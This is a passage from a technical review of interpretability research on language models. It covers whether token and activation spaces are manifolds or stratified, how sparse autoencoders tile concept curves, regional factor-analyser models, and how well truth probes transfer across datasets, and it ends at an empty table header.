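Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, had already used this method to estimate dimensions, without a formal test. On simple shapes, the median estimates were close to the true dimensions, at 0.96 for a circle, 1.90 for the surface of a sphere and 1.91 for a flat disc. They applied the method to GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. In GPT-2, the 1,694 tokens that contain a digit had a median dimension of about 16, compared with 498 for the rest. The tokens without digits formed two clusters. The low-dimensional cluster consisted mostly of whole words, many related to dates and current events, and word fragments became more common as the dimension rose.

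The curves for individual tokens often had "knees", where the slope changed abruptly. Robinson and colleagues (2024) concluded that the tokens form a stratified space and that a model's behaviour is therefore "necessarily locally, not globally, determined". This second conclusion would bear on whether a direction keeps one meaning across the space.

### Fiber bundles and the formal test

A knee can have a harmless explanation. If a small circle fits inside a long, narrow strip of paper, the area of paper it encloses grows with the square of the radius, so the slope is 2. Once the circle is wider than the strip, it can enclose more paper only along the strip's length, and the slope falls towards 1. Token embeddings might be similar, with a few long dimensions that carry most of the information and many short ones that amount to noise.

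The fiber bundle hypothesis allows for this. It describes the space as a base (the long direction of the strip) with a fiber (the short direction) attached at each point. The fibers must all have the same dimension and shape, up to smooth deformation. Robinson and colleagues (2025) prove that in a fiber bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows. Only a significant increase in slope is therefore evidence against a fiber bundle, whereas a significant change in either direction is evidence against a manifold without edges. An increase suggests that the token lies on a thin part of the space, close to a part with more dimensions.

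They tested every token in four models for changes of slope in two ranges of radius, at a significance level of 0.001. The table gives the number of rejections, and the median dimension in each range.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections, smaller radius | Fiber bundle rejections, larger radius | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
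|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, so it doesn't show that irregularities are common. It also doesn't show that the other tokens satisfy the hypothesis, because a failure to reject is not evidence for it.

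The rejection counts are close to what uncorrected tests would produce by chance. At a threshold of 0.001, testing 50,257 regular tokens once each would produce about 50 false rejections, and testing 32,016 would produce about 32. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, in which case this comparison doesn't apply. Even if the p-values are uncorrected, the smallest one in each model is still about 0.02 or below after multiplying by two tests per token. One real irregularity is enough to refute the claim that a model's whole token space is a gently curved manifold, so the rejection of that claim is fairly secure. The fiber bundle rejections are less secure, because only one of the 23, for the GPT-2 token "Xan", would remain significant after the same correction.

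A more basic problem is that the test counts tokens instead of measuring volume directly, so a change in token density can look like a change in dimension. Both papers treat the tokens as an even sample of the underlying space. Suppose instead that tokens lie along a straight line, with 5 per unit of length out to distance 1 on each side of a chosen token and 35 per unit beyond that. The chosen token has 10 neighbours within radius 1 and 80 within radius 2, as in the three-dimensional example, although the line has one dimension.

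The slopes are also harder to interpret in high dimensions. In 389 dimensions, the radius has to grow by only 1.2% for the number of neighbours to rise from 10 to 1,000, so the estimate depends on tiny differences in distance. Llemma-7B's median of 4,096, the full dimension of its embedding space, may be an artefact. The 2024 paper found that each Llemma-7B token it plotted had about 100 others at the same distance from it, possibly because of rounding. These equal distances make the start of the curve vertical.

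### Which tokens are irregular

About two-thirds of the tokens rejected in GPT-2 can only begin a word, such as "nuance" and "playground". In Pythia-6.9B, Robinson and colleagues describe nearly all the rejected tokens as fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own, though the list also includes "Hebrew", "psychotic" and "chairman". The rejected tokens in Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B include both kinds. Many ordinary tokens also begin words or are fragments, so these descriptions would be more informative alongside the share of such tokens in each vocabulary.

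Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities could arise because a token has several meanings. "Affect" and "monitor", which both fail the fiber bundle test, can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. This would connect the geometry with meaning, but the evidence is thin. "Malaysian" and "Thankfully" also fail the test, and many English words with several meanings do not. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies but very different irregular tokens, and we would expect more overlap if ambiguity were the main cause. Robinson and colleagues attribute the differences between the two models to training.

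### Whether irregularities reach the output

An irregularity in the embeddings would matter less if the later layers smoothed it out. Robinson and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which this doesn't happen. Let w be the number of tokens in the context, ℓ the dimension of the embedding space, and d the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain all the token embeddings. Someone collects the model's output for m tokens. If

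m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m,

then a generic transformer maps the space of input sequences into the output without tearing it or merging any points, so every irregularity survives. A suitable m exists if d is less than half of ℓ, provided the context is long enough. For Mistral-7B, with w = ℓ = 4,096 and d = 48, the first condition requires more than 96 output tokens. Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet the conditions with either estimate of dimension, but GPT-2 and Llemma-7B meet them only with the estimate from the larger radius.

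"Generic" means that the result holds for all transformers outside an exceptional set. A particular trained model could still be in that set, since training can favor merging inputs, such as two spellings of a word. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), the source of the theorem behind this result, provides some evidence from a real model. It estimated the local dimensions of 200 Llemma-7B tokens from the model's responses to prompts. The estimates distinguished low-dimensional tokens from others, although they were biased and more variable than estimates from the embeddings.

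Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable responses. They leave testing this to future work, and the theorem doesn't imply it. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged preserves a plane with a line through it, including the irregularity, but a small change in the input always produces an equally small change in the output. The 2024 paper argues that instability follows because transformers are continuous and must preserve the dimensions of the token space. But continuous functions can change dimension, as a projection does when it flattens a plane into a line, and continuity rules out sudden jumps in the output.

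The 2024 paper's practical example has a similar weakness. It attributes GPT-2's poor arithmetic to its number tokens lying close together on one low-dimensional piece, so that the model tends to treat them as interchangeable. In Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, nearly half the number tokens are isolated from all others, and both models handle numbers better. But both are also much larger, were trained differently, and have only 44 and 31 number tokens, against GPT-2's 1,694. Comparing three models can't separate the effect of token position from the effects of these other differences.

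### Evidence from later layers

These tests all use input embeddings, whereas probes and steering vectors usually work on activations in later layers, which also depend on context. *Curved Inference* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that the irregularities "may or may not persist" in the residual stream.

In the closest later test, *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to play a game in which it collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. They recorded its activations in the first transformer block for about 4,500 images from 250 games, and estimated dimensions from volume growth. The estimates fell into four clusters, from 6–8 up to 14–21. Images with many spotlights tended to have a high dimension, and in the two games they plotted step by step, the dimension rose around the time the agent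 collected a coin. Four of the eight growth curves they plotted had a slope that fell and then rose, which violates the fiber bundle hypothesis.

They judged those slopes by eye, without a significance test. Successive images from one game are also much alike, so the sample is probably far from even. Their main theorem shows that a stratified space can produce almost any growth curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes, so fitting the observed curves gives the stratified interpretation little support.

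For language models, the evidence is indirect and mixed. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) fitted a mixture of specialised "experts" to the embedding spaces of several models and reported strata that differ in dimension and sparsity. Such a fit describes strata but doesn't in itself reject a smoother alternative. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 22 and uniformly low curvature, and took this as support for a smooth manifold. But an overall estimate of dimension can hide strata. Curry and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on image data, which assumed a manifold when it averaged local dimensions. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that activations for prompts are regular enough locally to be grouped with their neighbours, even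 if no smooth manifold contains them all.

### Why strata do not imply local meanings

Even if later tests find strata throughout a language model, that wouldn't show that directions change meaning between strata, because a single global dictionary can produce strata.

Features can keep one meaning everywhere even when the activations do not form a manifold. Suppose three perpendicular directions in three-dimensional space each have one fixed meaning, and every activation uses one or two of them. Activations that use two directions lie on one of three planes, and those that use one lie on the lines where the planes cross. Because the planes cross, their union is a stratified space and not a manifold. Yet each coordinate gives the strength of its feature at every point.

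The same construction can fail the fiber bundle test. If the first two features occur together and the third occurs only alone, the activations form a plane with a line through it. Consider a point on the line at distance 1 from the plane, and suppose the line has 10 activations per unit of length and the plane has 10 per unit of area.

| Radius | Neighbours on the line | Neighbours on the plane | Total | Slope since the previous radius |
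|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 94 | 134 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 471 | 551 | 2.0 |

The slope rises from 1 to 2.7 when the ball reaches the plane, which a fiber bundle doesn't allow. These counts alone show that the space has parts of different dimension. But it would be wrong to infer from them that the third direction has a local meaning, since its projection measures the same feature everywhere.

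Sparse autoencoders assume this kind of structure on a larger scale, an assumption that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the dictionary-learning hypothesis. With 1,000 independent directions and 20 in use at a time, there are more than 10⁴¹ possible combinations, each with its own 20-dimensional piece of activation space. If some inputs use 5 directions and others 50, the pieces also differ in dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the model to features that occupy several dimensions each, but the list of features is still global. We should therefore expect local dimension to vary if the one-dictionary claim is true, so the variation can't be evidence against that claim.

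A space can also be a manifold without its directions keeping one meaning. In the earlier two-neuron network, activations with coordinates a and s can fill a flat plane, which is a manifold, yet the effect of raising a reverses as s changes. A concept can also lie on a smooth curve within one region and have no single direction there. Whether a space is a manifold is therefore weak evidence about whether its directions keep their meaning.

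Strata could still affect steering in another way. In the plane-and-line example, adding the third direction to a point on the plane moves it off both strata, where no ordinary activation lies. The direction still measures the same feature, but later layers were not trained on such points and may respond unpredictably.

To connect strata with meaning, researchers would have to test the same direction in two strata. They could start with GPT-2's two clusters of tokens without digits, fitting a direction for "begins with a capital letter" to the whole words in the low-dimensional cluster and checking whether it ranks the word fragments in the other cluster at chance or backwards. If it does, and a probe trained on both clusters also fails on held-out tokens, that would be strong evidence against the same-reading claim. To test the same-effect claim, they could move embeddings from both clusters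 the same distance along the direction, in the same sentences, and compare the changes in the log-odds of the next word. They would also have to compare pairs of tokens from the same cluster, because if the effect varies as much within a cluster as between the two, the boundary doesn't explain the variation.

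## Concepts on curves, and dictionary features that cover only part of them

A global dictionary gives each feature a fixed direction and a strength. This suits a property that is absent or present to some degree, but it is a less natural fit for a concept whose values form an order, such as temperature, or a cycle, such as the days of the week. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that differed mainly in one such value, for example "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations for days form a loop, those for years a helix, and those for temperatures a single strand from cold to hot.

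An SAE may have no single feature for the whole strand. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the company that did the research, describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end and another for extreme heat that fires at the other. Such features don't establish that temperature has no global direction and can be described only by features that each work within a region, as the example of a circle shows.

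### Eight features for a circle, or two

Suppose a concept's value is an angle θ, and the network stores it at the point (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE has eight features for it, with directions spaced 45° apart starting at 0°, and each fires when the activation lies less than 45° from its own direction. Each feature therefore covers 90° of the circle, and two features fire at every point except the eight that lie exactly on a feature's direction, where only that feature fires. The SAE can rebuild the point at 20° exactly, as 0.60 times the direction at 0° plus 0.48 times the direction at 45°. At 200° those two features are off, and the SAE uses the directions at 180° and 225° instead.

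Two fixed coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, describe every point on the same circle. At 20° they are 0.94 and 0.34. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it would need four directions to use these coordinates, a positive and a negative one for each axis. Alternatively, it could use two directions with strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative, and add a constant vector of (−1, −1) to every reconstruction.

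In the global solution, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of features rebuilds every point on the curve. They call the local solution tiling. Both solutions are exact in this example, so finding that an SAE has tiled a concept doesn't show that the concept lacks a global description.

A direction also keeps one meaning across the whole circle when features tile it. The projection onto the direction at 0° is cos θ, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the point moves to the opposite side, so it measures closeness to 0° everywhere on the circle. The SAE feature measures this only over part of the circle because the SAE sets its strength to zero elsewhere. In the same way, a "cold" feature can mean cold wherever it fires and still not help tell a mild day from a hot one, so reading the temperature requires the whole group of features.

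### Why training can favour tiling

SAE training usually minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features, often proportional to the sum of their activation strengths. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with this penalty on points from a circle. With more features, each covered a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of features on the circle.

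This is because two perpendicular directions need strengths of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, to reach the point at 45°, while a direction that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1. The table gives the average total strength over the circle when evenly spaced directions rebuild every point exactly.

| Number of directions | Angle between neighbours | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
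| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Going from 4 directions to 8 removes most of the avoidable penalty, and going to 24 adds little. But an SAE trained on a real network has to divide a limited dictionary among many concepts. If each extra feature for a common concept keeps reducing the loss slightly, the SAE may use features on that concept that could have represented rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues simulated this with one common concept whose loss fell slowly and many rarer ones that needed a single feature each. In the worst case they report, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts.

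The result depends on every point being the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. The likely reason is that a fixed threshold covers a different arc at each distance. A feature that fires when the projection onto its direction exceeds 0.71 covers 45° on either side at distance 1 and 69° at distance 2, but never fires at distance 0.5.

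Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, since a network can represent a concept more or less strongly, and they leave open whether real SAEs waste features on tiling. They also looked for very fine tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, where it should appear as features with almost identical directions. Few features had such a neighbour, and in one SAE that had some, the neighbours did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. This is good evidence against dozens of features tiling one simple curve, but it doesn't rule out coarser tiling, because neighbouring directions in the eight-feature circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

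### Tiling in Llama, and how to put the pieces together

Bhalla and colleagues found coarser tiling. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many features each needed to rebuild a known curve. Accuracy kept improving as features were added well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs were not using a small global group. Several overlapping features fired at each point, and the set changed gradually along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution and distinguish it from shattering, in which each stretch of the curve has its own feature.

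"Local" may not be the right word for some of the features for years. Most of the SAEs learned some features that fire on years with a particular last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 fires on only one year in ten, but it has the same meaning in 1907 and 1997. It covers a small part of one coordinate, the last digit, and the full range of the other, the decade.

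To recover whole curves, Goodfire groups features by when they fire rather than by how similar their directions are, because features on the same curve can point in very different directions. In the circle example, the features at 0° and 90° are perpendicular, as two features for unrelated concepts might be. Goodfire records which features are on for each activation and fits an Ising model, a statistical model that gives every pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires and for all the other features. Goodfire puts features with strong couplings of either sign in the same group, because features that cover parts of the same curve can overlap or exclude each other. It then examines the shape that the activations form in the space spanned by the group.

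On Llama-3.1-8B, the pipeline recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The direct check of the grouping method used only three features for each of three known concepts. In that check, couplings separated the concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not. Bhalla and colleagues still describe the pipeline as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

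### Regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues start from regions instead of assembling them afterwards. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, approximates an activation x in region k as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z,

where μ_k is the region's centroid (its average activation), the columns of W_k are ten local directions, and z holds the activation's ten coordinates along them. An activation can also belong partly to several regions. They fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each model. The largest therefore contains about 352,000 vectors. Rotating the ten directions of a region within the space they span gives an equally good fit, so only that space is well defined, and a single local direction need not correspond to a concept.

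One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation toward the region's centroid makes words such as "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. One local direction in the region promotes "League" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress". Other regions cover broad themes such as films. Broader concepts often span several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

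Shafran and colleagues also found that, weighted by size, 96% of the terms in the regional model's reconstructions were interpretable, against 29% for SAEs. But the two figures come from different tests. For the local part of the regional model, annotators judged whether an activation resembled its nearest neighbours in the region, while for SAEs a language model judged whether each feature's published description fitted the text. A poor description would count against an SAE feature even if the feature was coherent.

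The localization test checks whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. Researchers change that part and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The four variables are an entity's continent, country and language, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives one global set of perpendicular directions. DAS, a supervised method, uses labelled examples to find the best subspace for each variable.

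| Model | Variable | SAE | PCA | Regional model | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
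| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regional model beats SAEs on every variable, by 4 to 15 points. Part of the advantage may come from the training data. Shafran and colleagues fitted new regional models, with at most 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples and reported the scores from the best settings, but they took the SAE scores from the benchmark's creators.

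The steering test started every text with "I think that" and tried 15 strengths for each of 250 centroids or SAE features. A language model scored the texts for fluency and how well they matched the intended concept. On Gemma, the regional model's median score was roughly double that of SAEs. On Llama, its median was about a third higher, though layer 8 was an exception and pulled the average down. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

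The two methods steered differently, which matters for the same-effect claim. SAE steering adds a vector to the activation. Centroid steering replaces x with (1 − α)x + αμ, which also removes part of the original activation. At α = 0.5, this halves the distance between any two activations, whereas adding a vector leaves the distance unchanged. Moving toward a centroid therefore makes the result depend less on the starting point, whatever the centroid represents. In a smaller comparison on Gemma, centroids averaged 0.24 with this method but only 0.12 when Shafran and colleagues added them as vectors. SAE features scored 0.20 when added, so the centroids' advantage comes from moving activations toward them rather than adding them. Because every text began with the same three words, the test also can't show whether either kind of steering works equally well in different contexts.

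### Directions that matter in one region only

Shafran and colleagues repeated the localization test on Gemma using only the centroids. Accuracy hardly changed for continent, language and country, at 86%, 64% and 59%, but fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. An activation's region is therefore enough to identify facts about an entity about as well as the full model does, but the position of the answer depends on variation within regions.

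They then replaced the regions with a single factor analyser, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations. It matched the regional model on the three entity variables, so a global description of those variables works as well as a regional one. On answer position it reached only 35% in both language models, which they take as evidence that complex variables need local directions.

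The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The single analyser had only as many directions as one of the full model's regions, so it had far fewer directions overall as well as less locality. PCA, which also uses one global set of directions, reached 77.9% on Gemma, close to the regional model, and 74.3% on Llama, above the regional model. A global set of directions can evidently describe answer position, even if a very small set does not.

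A direction can also be useful in only one region because the property it measures rarely varies elsewhere. In Gemma's region for the word "developing", one local direction promotes words for illnesses, as in developing symptoms, and another promotes "countries" and "nations". These distinctions explain much of the variation among uses of "developing". They would explain little of the variation among words for rooms, for example, though the directions could still have the same meaning there. Shafran and colleagues report that adding a local direction to an activation from outside its region often promotes the same kind of words. They give selected examples and no success rate, but the examples suggest that at least some directions fitted in one region keep their effect in others.

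### Does the locality belong to the network or to the method?

The best evidence that the method creates the locality is that the locality changes with the method, even when the activations stay the same. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present at a time. By changing only how many features the SAE could use per activation, they moved it from shattering through capture to dilution. In Llama, different SAEs represented points on a known curve in closely similar ways, but their individual features differed. If the boundaries between tiles came from the network, we would expect them to be the same across SAEs.

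The regional model is even more likely to introduce locality itself, because it has to divide the space whether or not the network does. Suppose an activation is the sum of one of ten temperatures and one of ten languages, stored in separate subspaces. A global dictionary needs at most 20 directions, while a model that relies on centroids needs 100 centroids, one for each combination, such as cold weather in French. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this for dictionaries made of points. When two concepts occur together in perpendicular subspaces, points that describe their combinations can't also lie close to the values of one concept alone. The 100 regions in the example would look like evidence of local structure, even though both concepts have the same directions everywhere.

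However, the same method gives different results on different networks. As Shafran and colleagues increased the number of regions, Gemma's regions increasingly narrowed to particular words, while most of Llama's still covered broad themes with 32,000 regions. The fitting method alone can't explain that difference, so the regions must partly reflect how each network arranges its activations. But a network can arrange activations in clusters and still use the same directions in all of them.

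The curves are stronger evidence that something in the network itself is local, because they are visible in the activations before anyone trains an SAE. When a concept lies on a circle, as the numbers from 0 to 96 did in the earlier example, no single direction increases the value everywhere, whichever dictionary is used. The one-dictionary claim can still be true for such a concept, because two global coordinates describe every point on the circle.

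Bhalla and colleagues also found that moving Llama's activations along these curves changes its output to match. For each concept, they started from a prompt near the middle of the range and shifted its activation along a path through the average activations for successive values. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This shows that the model can use positions along the whole curve. They didn't test pushing the activation in one fixed direction, so the experiment doesn't show how far such a push could go before it stopped making the model's answer warmer.

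## Truth probes moved from one kind of statement to another

A network can lay out the many values of temperature along a curve, but truth has only two values, so a single direction from false to true could be enough to represent it. Several research groups have looked for such a direction by fitting a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. Some of their probes transferred almost perfectly, others performed at chance, and a few ranked false statements above true ones.

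### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. It worked on new topics, but its training data contained only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on statements containing "not", as *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%.

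Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler data and linear probes on three LLaMA-2 models. Each of their main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and two have negated versions. To find where the model stores whether a statement is true, they gave it a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced activations one at a time with those from a matching prompt about Toronto. Replacements at the end of the statement moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", so they took the activations for their probes from there.

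The direction that separated true from false city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for city statements and for their negations were roughly perpendicular, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite. Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved, truth and something like the close association between "Paris" and "France". A close association indicates truth in an affirmative statement but falsehood in a negated one. The log probability of the text follows the same pattern, correlating with truth at 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can rely on either feature, but one trained on both kinds of statement should have to rely on truth.

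Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into an equation. They approximate the activation for a statement from dataset i as

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ_i is the dataset's average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. This is the arrangement from the toy example in which a flipped direction exists alongside a constant one.

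They fitted both directions to layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, leaving out one of six topics each time. On the omitted topic, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction t_G also separated true from false statements when they were joined by "and" or "or" or translated into German, though the training data included neither type.

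The equation also predicts when a probe will reverse. A difference-in-means probe fitted on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. In negated statements, the step from false to true points along t_G − t_P. The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

As in the toy example, the probe transfers if t_G is longer and reverses if t_P is longer.

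Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether t_G or t_P is longer depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G became dominant. Probes trained on affirmative city statements behaved as the formula predicts, although Poulis and colleagues fitted them by logistic regression. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers they worked on both.

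Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition at layer 12, not a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. So a reversal under negation is compatible with a constant truth direction that is still weak at the layer tested.

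### How much transfer the wording can explain

A probe might appear to track truth when it only tracks the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well wording alone predicts truth by training classifiers on short sequences of words and characters from one dataset, without any language model, and testing them on another. Their accuracy is a floor that a probe must exceed to show that the model contributes anything. The table compares these floors with the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes. Chance is 0.50.

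| Training data | Test data | Wording-only floor | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows are the best evidence here for a shared truth direction. A comparison of two numbers has almost nothing in common with a claim about a Spanish word, yet the probe transfers almost perfectly, while a classifier that uses only wording is useless. This floor can't rule out every other explanation. The probe might detect that words like "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, which the floor classifier can't do because it has no knowledge of geography or Spanish. But the second row makes that unlikely,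 because relying on association would give the wrong answer on negated translations.

In the bottom row, the 13B probe is wrong almost every time. A simpler explanation than a truth direction that flips is that the probe relies on the number at the start of the statement. "Ninety is larger than x" is usually true and "ninety is smaller than x" is usually false, so a classifier that has learned to call statements true when they start with a large number will be wrong on the second dataset. The wording classifier does this and gets every answer wrong. It reaches 99% within the "larger than" dataset, so a high probe score there is no evidence of a truth direction.

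The floor of 0.35 for negated cities has a similar cause. The dataset repeats each city and country pair with the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs' original labels gets them wrong.

Marks and Tegmark argue that larger models have a more general representation of truth. Accuracy on the number comparisons fits this, rising from 0.07 to 0.55, but accuracy on the city statements falls from 0.75 to 0.37. A shifted threshold can't explain the 0.37, because a probe that ranks every true statement above every false one scores at least 0.50 on balanced data, wherever the threshold is set. One possible explanation is that the layer chosen for the 70B model comes before the directions align.

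### Probes for a model's own answers

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, whereas the experiments above used statements written in advance. Poulis and colleagues point out that the correctness of a model's answer is a different property from the truth of an input. Azizian and colleagues used seven sets of questions: three on general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two on mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K), one on biology (BioASQ) and one on reading comprehension (SQuAD). Another language model judged the answers against reference answers. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other models gave similar results.

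Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between those datasets and biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between probe directions was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but below 0.5 for most pairs. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes to use as few coordinates as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates. They concluded that models have several "geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

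The geometric evidence is weaker than the word "orthogonal" in the paper's title suggests. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Probes that use separate coordinates may also still use the same information, because when several coordinates carry the same signal, a sparse probe keeps a few of them, and two probes can keep different ones.

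The transfer results are more convincing. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the tasks and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task they left out. They also used labelled examples from the seventh task to search for the best weighted sum of the six separate probes, but it did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. A classifier made of 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them did no better than the linear probe.

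Because of these failures, a probe can accept more wrong answers than intended. When Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, ordinary probes accepted 34% on average on a new task, and more than 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most conservative calibration method reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

One explanation is that the model stores correctness differently in each task. Another is that the probes learned something else, such as how hard the question is. A biology question and a sum can be hard for different reasons, so a probe for difficulty might not transfer even if the model had a single direction for correctness.

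Poulis and colleagues removed some of these differences by varying the difficulty of a task while keeping the subject the same. One task was to check how many of the listed cities are in a given country, with two cities in the easier version and five in the harder one. On the five-city version, a probe trained on two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on five scored 0.82. The five-city activations therefore contain linear information about truth that the two-city probe doesn't recover. On arithmetic with three operations, by contrast, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 with one prompt, so there was little information for any linear probe to find.

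Instructions in the prompt also affect how well truth probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probe directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and transfer between them dropped sharply at some layers. But the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred poorly without it and reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Context can therefore make truth directions more similar or less similar, and it can even reverse a direction within one conversation.

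### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. Their main experiments use layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the seven datasets in the table.

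| Dataset | Example labelled true or honest | Example labelled false or lying |
|---|---|---|
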